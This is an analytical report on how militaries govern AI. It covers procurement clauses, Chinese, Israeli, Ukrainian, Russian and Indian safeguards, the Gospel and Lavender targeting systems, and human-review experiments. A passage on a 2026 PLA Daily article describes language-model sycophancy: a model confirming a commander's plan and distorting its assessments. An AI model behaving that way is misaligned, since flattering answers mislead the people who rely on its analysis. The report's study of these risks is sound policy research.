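Goussac and Boulanin of SIPRI, like Persi Paoli and Afina, see procurement as a way to turn principles into specific duties. They drew on official documents, interviews and a closed workshop. Many militaries want to buy AI faster, and the researchers found it hard to establish how those militaries apply their commitments in the new processes.

The most important stages of a purchase are the specification and the contract. A military can include measurable requirements in the specification, which is cheaper than adding them to a finished product. The contract then determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for failures. Goussac and Boulanin also want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test methods. They stress that the buyer must be able to test a supplier's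 claims independently.

A contract clause for the launcher detector might define "reliability" as finding 90 percent of launchers in snow and wrongly flagging fewer than 1 percent of other objects. The supplier would hand over records of where its training data came from, and the Army would test the detector on its own images before paying. Each new version would have to pass the same test. If the detector failed in its first winter, the Army could cite the clause instead of arguing about what "reliable" means.

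The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 says contracting teams must require suppliers to show their competence and to justify their confidence in any third-party software they use. But in 2025 the ministry's organisations reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms and for staff qualified to check the results. The ministry warned that these gaps could duplicate work and frustrate suppliers.

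British defense procurement has since become faster. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) examines reforms that include a three-month fast lane for AI, open since April. The think tank argues that speed alone does not address AI's particular features, because telling whether a system works as intended takes specialist judgment. It wants the ministry to develop that judgment, redesign its contracts and help create a market for independent assurance.

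Britain also depends on American technology, so it must often judge models it did not build and cannot fully inspect. In the June letter, the ministry's leaders promised to work with Washington to gain access to the most advanced US models. Cole and Wilkinson report that some British policymakers fear a "kill switch" and growing dependence on an unreliable ally. A contract could require the supplier to give notice before changing or withdrawing a model, but it could not guarantee supply if the US government ordered the supplier to stop.

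## What safeguards has China's military proposed or adopted?

China's military has published many warnings about AI but few rules. In a non-binding 2023 paper, researchers at its Academy of Military Science proposed safeguards much like Western ones: introducing generative AI gradually, combining it with human work, and tracing what it produces. The defence ministry said in March 2026 that military AI should remain under human control, which leaves open how much control is enough. Meanwhile, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, has been trying out AI quickly and widely.

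Most of what outsiders know comes from three kinds of source, and only the first can bind anyone.

| Evidence | Who stands behind it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations and official statements | The Central Military Commission (the high command), the defence ministry or a unit's leaders | What personnel must do, or what the leadership says in public |
| Articles in the military press | *PLA Daily*, the commission's official newspaper | What the leadership wants officers to read |
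| Papers by PLA researchers | Authors at military academies and universities | Ideas under discussion |

Patents and tenders add some evidence about practice, but a patented invention may never enter service, and companies that sell AI have a reason to exaggerate. Recorded Future used all these sources except regulations in its 2025 study of Chinese military intelligence, and it cautions that its sources do not necessarily represent PLA policy.

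### Rules and official statements

On 11 March 2026, the ministry answered a question about the Pentagon's dispute with American AI companies by cautioning against using AI in battlefield decisions about lethal force, according to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) in *PLA Watch #18*, an Asia Society newsletter. It warned that relying too heavily on AI could weaken accountability and ethics in war, and called for more international coordination on rules. Morris and colleagues call this criticism hypocritical because the PLA is developing similar tools. That charge goes a little far, since an army can build such tools and still keep people in charge of them. But the statement was an answer to a press question, not an order, and it gives Chinese officers no guidance on how long to spend checking a target.

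On 30 July China's leader, Xi Jinping, who heads the Central Military Commission, told the Party's Politburo that the PLA should make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies". Varma (2026) reports in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* that Xi also called for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation". Xi's instructions carry great weight in the PLA, but his remark about testing concerned combat capabilities in general and set no error rate or test method for AI.

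The clearest published examples of enforcement concern secrecy and reputation, not accuracy. *莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口* (roughly, "Don't let the 'AI helper' become a leak"; 何 and 陈, 2026) describes a soldier in a People's Armed Police unit in southern China who wanted an AI app to plan his fitness training. His platoon leader stopped him as he was about to enter the standards and scoring rules for a five-kilometre armed run, because someone could use such details to work out the unit's training intensity. The unit now issues "AI safe-use cards" that list points to consider before typing anything into an app. Following the cards helps protect secrets but does not prevent the app from giving bad advice.

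The authorities also punish civilians who use AI to invent stories about the military. In June 2026, a PLA media account exposed several fabricated stories and videos, and the accounts that spread them were penalized, according to Global Times' *PLA media exposes AI-generated military disinformation with online accounts penalized* (2026). These penalties help protect the PLA's image, but they don't protect its commanders from mistakes made by the PLA's own AI.

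Recorded Future's study mentions no published PLA counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 or Britain's JSP 936. It also describes no binding duty to label AI-written intelligence, no test standard for military AI and no set of ethics rules. However, Recorded Future did not set out to compile regulations, and the PLA may keep such rules secret. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for "intelligentized" warfare, its term for war that relies on AI. Bresnick thinks the PLA has kept the term vague on purpose.

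### The four proposals of 2023

The fullest Chinese proposal for safeguards on intelligence work is a November 2023 paper by staff at the Academy of Military Science's information research centre. It covers defence science and technology intelligence, the study of other countries' weapons and military research. Recorded Future summarises the paper.

The authors wanted generative AI to help analysts learn unfamiliar subjects, find connections in large collections of documents and consider more explanations. They also suggested that AI could check analysts' conclusions for bias, which reverses the usual arrangement of a person checking the machine. But they warned of "unprecedented uncontrollability" and named several risks:

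- Rivals could use AI to forge technical documents and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).
- No language models existed specifically for this kind of intelligence.
- Generative AI handled uncertain and biased information poorly.
- Developers lacked suitable training text, partly because the best material was secret.
- Models could leak data or reach conclusions that nobody could explain.

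The paper made four proposals in response. The table applies them to an imaginary team studying a foreign missile engine.

| Proposal | What the team might do |
|---|---|
| Introduce generative AI gradually and evaluate its effects | Let a model translate papers first, count its mistakes, and only then let it draft assessments |
| Improve text collections and models | Collect reliable engine reports and train a specialised model on them |
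| Combine human and AI work in repeated rounds | Have the model write a draft, an analyst correct it, and the model revise it |
| Develop technology to trace and verify AI-generated content | Link every thrust figure to a document and flag any figure without one |

The first proposal is a norm of caution, and the last resembles the American rules on data provenance. As summarised, the proposals omit details needed to enforce them, such as how many mistakes should halt a model's introduction, who can reject a draft, and whether an urgent request can skip the checks.

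They also only partly address the first risk on the list, because tracing a false thrust figure to a forged report does not show that the report was forged.

### "Unsuitable for direct use"

PLA researchers warned more sharply in 2024. In February, researchers from the same centre wrote that tools like ChatGPT could make command systems much more intelligent, but that the tools' limits could also cause catastrophe in those systems. In June, researchers from the academy and two civilian universities judged that language models hallucinated too badly to be used directly in open-source intelligence, which relies on public material such as news reports and social media.

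The June paper used its warning to argue for specialised models rather than for waiting. It described adapting Llama 13B, a model from the American company Meta, to military open-source intelligence, and claimed that the result could support analysis, planning and command decisions. Extra training may reduce errors in a familiar subject, but someone still has to check the drafts. The paper also assessed the models of early 2024, so its verdict does not show how often current ones fail.

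Chinese experts had already been worried about testing. Bresnick examined 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI, 20 of them by people affiliated with the PLA. Several experts complained that China lacked standards for military data and for testing intelligent weapons. Others noted that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Researchers at a naval academy wrote that staff recorded some military data on paper and seldom digitised it. Developers also have little combat data because China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and exercises are a poor substitute.

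Some of the experts' proposals were practical, such as standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles and separate tests of each component before engineers connect them. A drone that works alone might fail in a swarm, for instance, because it misreads a message from a nearby drone. The PLA may have adopted some of these ideas since 2022 without announcing it.

A later review, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), found more attention to the people who use AI. The study, for the research organisation RAND, covered more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. Some Chinese authors feared that users would miss AI's errors because they could not imagine mistakes so unlike human ones. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that because a model cannot take responsibility, its users must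 ask suitable questions, understand its limits and establish who is accountable.

Researchers have proposed standard training courses, a library of example cases, and displays that adjust recommendations to the level of uncertainty. These measures could make human review more than a formality, in part because officers who had studied past mistakes would have a better idea of where to look for new ones.

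Wang and colleagues found little discussion of AI escalating a conflict or escaping human control, whereas most authors Bresnick cites worried about strategic stability. The difference may reflect how the articles were selected rather than a decline in concern among Chinese researchers. Bresnick's search terms included "strategic stability" and "nuclear weapons", which would have favoured articles about those dangers, while RAND's sample leaned more towards military engineering and logistics.

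### Patents and procurement

In December 2024, before the problems had been resolved, the Academy of Military Science research centre behind the 2023 proposals applied for a patent on a model that turns English-language websites into Chinese intelligence briefs. According to Recorded Future, the centre argues in the application that general models lack the understanding and judgment that military open-source work requires. It again proposed more training as the remedy.

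A research academy belonging to Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, applied for a patent on a larger design in October 2024 and received it in May 2025. The inventors proposed training a language model on data from spies, intercepted signals, satellite images, technical analysis and public sources to support every stage of the intelligence cycle.

Under the Norinco design, military specialists would filter and correct one of the training datasets. A template for information searches includes fields for the model to report its data sources, timestamps and locations. An analyst could use those fields to spot an old photograph, provided the model took them from real records rather than inventing them. The model would also help evaluate the accuracy of intelligence. This could catch careless errors, but a model may repeat its own mistakes when it checks its own work. Recorded Future's summary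 does not mention a requirement that a person approve each report.

One tender suggests that buyers want the tracing technology proposed in 2023. In August 2024, a research institute of the state shipbuilding company sought tools for a "source tracing" and "evidence-based" generative AI model for science and technology intelligence. The institute also wanted people to be able to score and rank the model's answers. The request closely matches two of the academy's proposals, better text collections and traceable output, but it does not show that the tools worked.

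The adoption of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, looks less gradual. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its name began to appear in military and defence-industry procurement documents in February. By late May, Recorded Future had found more than 150 references, though some came from the same documents. These records do not show whether the PLA used DeepSeek for intelligence. However, the contractor TRS reported supplying an open-source intelligence model to military customers, and in its annual report it described the underlying model as DeepSeek's.

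The first of the 2023 proposals called for gradual introduction and evaluation, but no published evaluation accompanies the rush of purchases that Recorded Future describes. Fast buying does not prove careless use, since an office could buy a model and then spend a year testing it on old reports.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a later CSET study, examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI and related technology, published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to predict social unrest and political tension from news and business data, combine intelligence about a target automatically, and support targeting decisions. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once.

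Most of the requests in the CSET study had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as a sign of experiments and prototypes. Small trials are a sensible way to introduce AI cautiously, because an army can drop a failed prototype without losing much money. But they protect users only if someone measures the failures and has the authority to stop the project. A public request for bids rarely shows whether a project meets these conditions.

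The requests may also exaggerate how much AI the PLA has in service. Wang and colleagues found many reports of AI in PLA logistics, such as warehouse management, but only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up combat decisions. Their review ended in mid-2025, though they added a January 2026 Chinese television report about researchers testing a single operator's control of more than 200 drones, which flew in formation and carried out reconnaissance. If the drones carried weapons, one operator could not examine 200 targets in the time available, so any human control would have to come mainly from the orders given before launch.

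### What PLA Daily tells officers

The military press regularly insists that people must remain in command. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles for phrases that gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility. The number of AI articles containing such phrases rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, mostly because the newspaper published more articles about AI. The total number of articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share containing such phrases grew only from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent.

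In one of the best-known examples, published on New Year's Eve 2024, the newspaper said that AI should work alongside commanders, "enhancing rather than replacing human agency", according to DT Next, an Indian news site. It argued that people can respond creatively to a changing battle, while AI is limited by its algorithms. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) also reports that the newspaper favoured a model in which humans plan and AI executes.

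This formula is compatible with strict human control but does not require it. The drone that searches a valley for launchers by itself would fit the formula, because a human plans that mission and the AI executes it.

Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* describes a *PLA Daily* article of 9 June 2026 that called sycophancy in language models a "severe threat" to the military. The article blamed the way developers train models, including their use of human feedback. A model that favours pleasing answers may confirm a commander's existing plan, distort its assessment and ignore the alternatives. The newspaper mentioned command, intelligence assessment and wargaming (simulated conflict), and called for countermeasures.

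An officer could act on this warning without special technology by asking a model an open question, then having another model look for evidence against the answer. This would take only minutes, though both models might share the same fault. The newspaper's warning is useful because it identifies the problem in the kinds of work where it could do the most harm. But like other press articles, it does not require anyone to change how they write prompts.

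Other articles address trust and organisation. Morris and colleagues describe PLA commentary on a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors destroy confidence in AI-assisted decisions and weaken the commander's authority. *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms"), published in *PLA Daily* on 1 October 2026, argues that technical superiority does not automatically produce fighting power, just as muskets and tanks did not change war by themselves.

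But *PLA Daily* also urges the PLA to move faster. Liu (2026) reports that in April 2026 the newspaper pointed to American and Israeli use of AI against Iran and called the moment a "turning point". In an earlier *PLA Daily* article described by Wang and colleagues, two authors from an air defence brigade imagined software that would receive a list of targets, assign weapons to them and then finish by "autonomously closing the kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. A commander might still write the target list, but would have little opportunity to stop a mistake after that.

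Senior officers have made similar proposals in research journals. Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, describes an article in *China Military Science* by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wanted AI to automate decisions in real time. Another article in the same journal recommended that people and machines make decisions together. Neither article sets policy, but they show that how much to automate is still unsettled despite the newspaper's principle.

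### Party control and honest reporting

Xi wants modern forces that are also loyal to the Party. Human command serves that aim, because the Party can promote, discipline or dismiss an officer but cannot hold an algorithm responsible for a lost battle. But Lim found that *PLA Daily* defended human command on operational grounds more than 20 times as often as on grounds of Party control. Lim cautions that the two kinds of argument are hard to separate in the PLA, since an argument about a commander's duties can also serve a political purpose.

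Xi's purges have removed many of the commanders this safeguard depends on. In January 2026 China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. By August only two of the commission's seven members remained: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline officer who has never commanded troops in the field.

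CSET found that the PLA sees AI decision-support systems partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. The PLA complains of "five incapables", which include officers' difficulty in judging a situation and making operational decisions independently. This is a problem for human review, because an officer who struggles to judge a battle without software will also struggle to recognise when the software is wrong. Training could help, but more capable software alone will not make officers better reviewers.

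Political pressure can also distort the information that AI receives. According to Recorded Future, pressure to conform to Party ideology reportedly makes Chinese intelligence less objective and encourages analysts to assume the worst of foreign governments. A model trained on their reports would probably learn the same biases. For example, it might describe a routine naval exercise as preparation for an attack because analysts had described similar exercises that way. A reviewer who shared their assumptions would not notice the mistake.

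Researchers at a Chinese police university worry about the opposite bias. In June 2024 they warned that ChatGPT could spread "Western capitalist values" and false information based on "ideological neutrality". In the United States, by contrast, Directive 203 requires analysts to be independent of political considerations. The police researchers do not speak for the PLA. Wang and colleagues found no PLA journal article specifically about developing "politically reliable" AI, and they suggest that the PLA may simply assume its models will follow the Party's line. Ideological bias is therefore a plausible danger, but nobody outside China has published tests of the PLA's own models that would show how serious it is.

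Officers who fear punishment may report what their superiors want to hear. If several brigades reported that 90 percent of their vehicles worked when only 60 percent did, planning software that relied on those reports would count on one and a half times as many vehicles as the brigades could send, and provenance records would not expose the error.

At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary regulations that warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The regulations bind the PLA and could improve the data behind its AI by discouraging false reports, though Lim does not describe them as AI rules. Because they rely on punishment, they may also give officers another reason to hide bad news.

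Lim found that *PLA Daily* often discusses flawed training data and, separately, fabricated reports. The term for "data fabrication" appeared in six articles in 2025 and 24 in the first half of 2026. None of the articles in Lim's search connected political pressure on officers to errors in military AI. PLA experts may see the connection but be unable to print it, because that would mean blaming Xi's campaign. Lim describes a likely risk but offers no example of a Chinese military model that false reports have corrupted.

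The risk also varies between systems. A program that recommends which brigade to send depends on brigades' accounts of their own readiness, but a program that finds ships in satellite images does not. The PLA could compare readiness reports with maintenance records and surprise inspections before giving them to a model, but this would work only if inspectors could safely report that a superior's figures were false.

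## What rules apply in Israel, Ukraine, Russia and India?

Israel's armed forces say that a trained analyst must examine every target their software suggests, but intelligence officers who used the software in Gaza described a much quicker check. Ukrainian military lawyers have helped write detailed but non-binding guidelines for drones. Russia's defence ministry has published a general concept for weapons that use AI, and India has five principles for judging whether military AI is trustworthy. In all four countries, outsiders know more about the principles than about the procedures.

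### What Gospel and Lavender do

Gospel, an AI system called Habsora in Hebrew, points Israeli analysts to buildings and other objects that may belong to an armed group. Another AI system, Lavender, points them to people who may belong to one. A former intelligence officer quoted in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* said Gospel let the army run a "mass assassination factory".

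+972 and its sister publication, Local Call, released their investigation of Lavender in April 2024. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' accounts, reported that Lavender's scores ran from 1 to 100 and that it had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

Someone has to decide how high a score makes a person a possible target. Sylvia (2025) points out that a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. If officers lowered the threshold from 90 to 70, for example, the list would grow and probably contain more mistakes, even with the same software. The armed forces have not published a threshold, and their official account does not mention scores.

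### Israel's approval steps

Israel's armed forces (IDF, 2024) published that account in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. They reject the claim that either program selects targets by itself. They describe a standard operating procedure that binds all their intelligence officers, and a wider targeting process that ends with a commander. The table compares their account with the one in the 2024 investigation, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database.

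| Step | What the IDF says its rules require | What the investigation reported |
|---|---|---|
| Software | It directs analysts to relevant intelligence and cannot be the sole basis for a target | Lavender marked people as targets, with errors in about 10 percent of cases |
| Intelligence review | A trained analyst examines the evidence, and an authorised officer approves the target | One source spent about 20 seconds per target, mainly to check that the person was male |
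| Decision to strike | A commander weighs the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians | The army systematically attacked marked people at home, usually at night with their families present |

In its main reply to the investigation, the IDF said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" before identifying a target, according to a later article in the AI Incident Database. A military spokesman quoted by Space War said that both an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target.

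Both accounts could be accurate, because one describes the rules and the other describes what some officers did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that both place a person between the software and the strike. They differ on whether that person did any real analysis. The article argues that Lavender's list could be a useful starting point if enough analysts then studied every name.

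A rough calculation suggests that longer checks were possible. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 15 minutes per name, the work would take 9,250 hours, or about a month for 40 analysts working eight hours every day. A thorough check might take longer than 15 minutes, but an army could find 40 analysts if it made the work a priority.

At the reported error rate of 10 percent, the list of 37,000 names would contain 3,700 mistakes. That is not an estimate of how many people died by mistake, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 marked people were marked by mistake, and that five of those 100 are women. A reviewer who checks only that each person is male will catch the five women and approve the 95 men.

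### What the Israeli account leaves open

The IDF summarises its operating procedure but does not reproduce it. The summary gives no minimum review time, required number of sources or acceptable error rate, and it does not describe any testing of either program. Outsiders therefore know who must approve a target, but not how much work each person must do.

The word "independent" also allows a fairly weak check. Under the rules for Gospel, analysts examine a suggestion in light of the sources behind it, and consult other information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could therefore reread the same old record that caused the software's error. In the case of Building 14, that analyst would also conclude that the school was a barracks.

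According to the IDF, Lavender organises intelligence that analysts have already assessed, and staff regularly update the database and verify its data. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Gospel, Lavender and two other Israeli tools, one that monitors evacuations and another, known as "Where's Daddy?", that tracks when a marked person reaches a particular place. Its later briefing, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), concludes that all four rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting Lavender's model while it was in use. If there was none, an analyst who rejected a wrong name would protect that person, but the software could repeat the mistake.

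The armed forces' statements are hard to reconcile. In November 2023 they acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", but they now insist that the programs cannot generate targets. In 2023 they may have meant only that the tools speed up human work.

In a Washington Post report republished by the NZ Herald, the IDF said that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made targeting more accurate. According to Sylvia, the IDF had not allowed outsiders to examine the systems as of May 2025. Its current account gives no accuracy figures. The most useful figures would be the average review time and the share of suggestions that analysts rejected. If about one in ten of the people marked had been marked by mistake and analysts rejected almost nobody, the review was failing, whatever the written procedure required.

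Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot use time pressure as an excuse for skipping long reviews if its own choice of an AI system created that pressure. The argument is strongest for a target that will still be there tomorrow, such as a building, and weaker for a rocket crew about to fire, although even then the law requires all feasible precautions.

### Ukraine's wartime testing

Ukraine adopted AI while fighting an enemy with more soldiers and equipment. In the Ministry of Defence's *AI-driven army*, Danylo Tsvok calls AI an "asymmetric response to the enemy's numerical advantage". Tsvok heads Defense AI Center A1, which the ministry set up in March 2026. The ministry describes using AI at every stage from finding a target to assessing the damage. Much of the demand for "last mile" guidance comes from jamming. AI also guides drones that intercept other drones, and remotely operated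 gun turrets that keep soldiers away from forward positions. Ukraine is exploring swarms in pilot projects.

The war has also changed how Ukraine tests such weapons. Military units try out the centre's products directly. The armed forces have approved a concept for using AI and formed special units to test the technology in combat and report back, according to dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine approved the concept of using AI*. The article describes the purpose of these units but gives no rules from the concept on human review and no error rate that would keep a product from other troops.

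Combat testing exposes a drone to real jamming, weather and camouflage, which a test range can only imitate. Results also arrive quickly enough for engineers to respond to the enemy's latest tactics. But if a drone fails to return, its makers may not know whether the cause was a software error or enemy fire. A failed test may also kill someone. Human Rights Watch accepts that developers should keep improving systems once they are in use, but it objects to experimenting on real people before anyone has established how a system behaves. It adds that data from one war may be a poor guide to another, which matters for Britain's plan to train its military AI on Ukrainian data.

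In a submission to the United Nations, Ukraine lists excessive reliance on AI among the main risks of military AI, because people could lose control of critical military processes. It also warns that hasty use of immature AI in weapons, especially AI that identifies targets badly, could increase civilian casualties. Ukraine does not explain in the submission how it prevents either problem in its own forces.

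*Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, presents the issue as a balance between survival, autonomy and ethics. Survival is a good reason to shorten the approval process, but a weaker one for skipping checks that take seconds, such as confirming that a drone's emergency stop works.

### Who decides in Ukraine?

In dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine explained where AI is already being used*, the communications department of Ukraine's armed forces says that AI is not built into command and decision-making. It says that integrating AI in this way would first require thorough checks, testing and training, because "the price of errors can be too high". The department considers intelligence analysis the most promising use, and says that only the responsible military staff make decisions based on the results.

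The AI centre at Ukraine's defence ministry expects future software to build a picture of the battlefield, help plan operations and suggest which forces to use. Its head told Reuters that the side whose system has more data, understands it better and "proposes solutions" will gain the advantage (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). Staff could then face the narrowed choice that Annett and Giordano warn about.

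Tsvok also discussed human control in an LB.ua interview, *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026), whose title means roughly "The question is not how to reach 100 percent autonomy". The centre describes its approach as "human in the loop", but the ministry's English summary of the interview covers the weapons and omits this approach. The omission may be an editing accident, but a foreign reader who relied on the summary would not learn that the centre had any policy on human control.

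Some troops describe much more independent weapons. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, headlined a report on AI at the front "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator." A person quoted in its introduction said the AI could see a target from a kilometre away even if the pilot could not. If the pilot then confirms the target, a person is still in the loop, but they are approving a square on a screen rather than a vehicle they can recognise.

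Rules for data are also at an early stage. More than 100 companies are training models through Brave1 Dataroom, a joint project of Ukraine's defence ministry and Palantir, according to dev.ua. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's action plan for the national AI strategy calls for a defence data centre by December 2026 to support secure data exchange at home and abroad. Security protects the data from theft and tampering, but someone also has to check that the labels are correct. If an image of a tractor is labelled "armoured vehicle", more than 100 companies could train on the same mistake.

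### Ukraine's guidelines for drones

The most detailed Ukrainian text on responsible use is Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues* (2025), published by a Swiss humanitarian organisation. Two of its four authors serve in the legal department of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military branch for drones, and the defence ministry's lawyers advised them. It covers drones with and without AI. Its main recommendations are that:

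- two independent sources should confirm a target where feasible
- crews should suspend an attack if they doubt that the target is military
- people should have meaningful control over both the choice of target and the moment of attack
- autonomous drones should operate only where planners know how many civilians are present, they can monitor the area continuously and a person can intervene
- each autonomous drone should go through technical certification, a weapons review and a check of its emergency stop before combat
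- units should keep logs of the target, the reasons for attacking it, the munitions and the results

The Ukrainian guidelines would require a person to control the choice of each target and the timing of each attack. They are stricter on this point than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which can allow a drone to choose its own targets.

The Ukrainian guidelines are recommended reading rather than an order. Under their checklist, "launch is not permitted" until someone has confirmed every point, but a superior commander can authorise the launch anyway. Some of the underlying duties are still legally binding. Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 requires it to review new weapons, even though the guidelines only recommend a review. Ukrainian law also punishes war crimes, and both operators and commanders can be held responsible.

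The guidelines are hardest to apply when a drone is jammed. Under the guidelines, an autonomous drone that loses contact should switch to a safe mode by returning to base, shutting down or disabling itself. Ukraine buys last-mile guidance so that a drone can continue its attack after losing contact. If the pilot has already picked the target, the drone probably falls outside the guidelines' definition of an autonomous system, so the safe-mode rule may not apply. But under other sections, crews should identify the target again during the attack and stay ready to stop it. They can't do either without a link, so a pilot could not call off the drone if a school bus pulled up beside the target in the last ten seconds.

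The armed forces could reduce this risk by limiting how far or how long a drone may fly after losing contact, which would leave less time for the scene to change. The guidelines do not set such a limit.

Other recommendations are easier to build into software. Delta, Ukraine's main battlefield system, already includes a map of cultural sites so that planners can avoid them. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) treats Delta as a central part of Ukraine's military AI, alongside Palantir's products and drones from a company founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Planners who open the map see a warning even if they have never read the guidelines, but it protects only the sites that someone has entered.

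### Russia's concept and a drone in Ukraine

Russia's defence ministry has set out its policy in a concept for developing and using weapons with AI, which Russia presented to a UN expert group in 2023. The document can give developers and commanders common principles, but applying them to a drone also requires test standards, orders to operators and a decision about who may approve an attack. It is much less clear how the ministry handles those steps for the drones it uses in Ukraine.

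Human Rights Watch names Russia's Zala Lancet, a drone that destroys itself when it strikes, and Ukraine's Saker Scout as examples of autonomous weapons with AI in critical functions. It also notes that Russia has publicly demonstrated drone swarms.

A more specific allegation, published in August 2026, was that a Russian drone had chosen its own target and killed three people (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). In the wreckage, Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small computer that can run image recognition on board. The object-recognition software was unencrypted, so they could read the code that specified what the drone should look for.

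That discovery is good evidence that the drone could recognise objects, but weaker evidence that no person chose the target, because a last-mile drone can carry similar equipment and attack only what its pilot has selected. Investigators would need to find out whether the drone had a working link and whether an operator had marked a target before impact. Independent experts should also examine the code, because Ukraine is at war with Russia. If the account is right, no person reviewed the final choice of target, and the main remaining safeguards were the drone's programming and the orders given before launch.

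The readable code could help establish responsibility. If the software was written to detect any vehicle rather than only military ones, its developers had built a weapon that could not distinguish an army lorry from a civilian one. If it was written to detect only tanks and hit a car, the fault would lie in its accuracy, and investigators would want to know what tests it had passed.

### India's framework for trustworthy AI

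India launched its Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework on 17 October 2024. The official release, reproduced by the defence ministry's research organisation (DRDO, 2024), describes it as a risk-based framework built for defence. It has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework sets criteria under these principles for evaluating a system, and separate guidelines give measures for meeting them during development.

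The release lists the five principles but not the detailed criteria, so a buyer could not learn from it how many launchers a detector is allowed to miss. The principles do not include human review, though the criteria may. A system could be reliable, secure and transparent and still give an operator only five seconds to reject a target.

India's ETAI framework is meant for developers and evaluators, and DRDO has a leading role in putting it into practice. At the launch, General Anil Chauhan, India's top military officer, stressed that AI must work as intended and withstand attacks by adversaries. The release describes ETAI as a "structured approach" and mentions no penalty for ignoring it.

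The wider system is similarly loose, according to *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gowri, 2025), a paper from the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, an Indian think tank. India has a Defence AI Council to give strategic direction and a project agency to support the armed forces, but Gowri finds no "explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms". The forces rely on internal practice and face no statutory penalty if they fall short. India's defence purchasing rules have explicitly covered AI projects since April 2024, so the defence ministry could make ETAI binding on suppliers by writing its criteria into contracts.

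Data is another weak point. Gowri reports that defence and intelligence organisations build their AI separately and lack common standards for exchanging data. The paper recommends digital signatures and cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file. These would reveal tampering with the entry for Building 14, but not that the entry was out of date, because an old file still passes the check if nobody has altered it.

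Gowri treats close human control as a stage that forces can eventually leave. People would first work in the loop, then supervise from on the loop as accuracy improved, and finally hand some operations over to the system entirely. The paper makes each step depend on confidence in the system but does not define how much is enough. A force could set a maximum error rate for each step and return to closer control if performance fell.

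Another paper from the think tank CAPSS, *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, proposes a firmer rule. Under "a binding standard", no AI targeting recommendation could lead to an attack without two separate steps of human authorisation. Rules of engagement would specify where AI may propose targets, where people must deliberate, and which kinds of target AI may never recommend alone. The two steps would add most protection if the second person looked at evidence the first had not seen, because two people who each glance at the same score for 20 seconds would probably approve the same mistake.

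## Does human review catch the machine's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of a machine's errors, but no military is known to have published how many they catch in war. In experiments, military personnel have been more sceptical of AI than the usual warnings about automation bias suggest. Outdated records are a different weakness. During the 2026 US campaign against Iran, American forces probably struck a school because their records still listed the site as military, according to reports of a preliminary US inquiry.

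### Experiments with the public and with cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, could tell if a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten more with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

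People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Participants with the least background in AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among those with some background, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But these figures count changes for better and for worse, so the most knowledgeable people may also have ignored some good advice.

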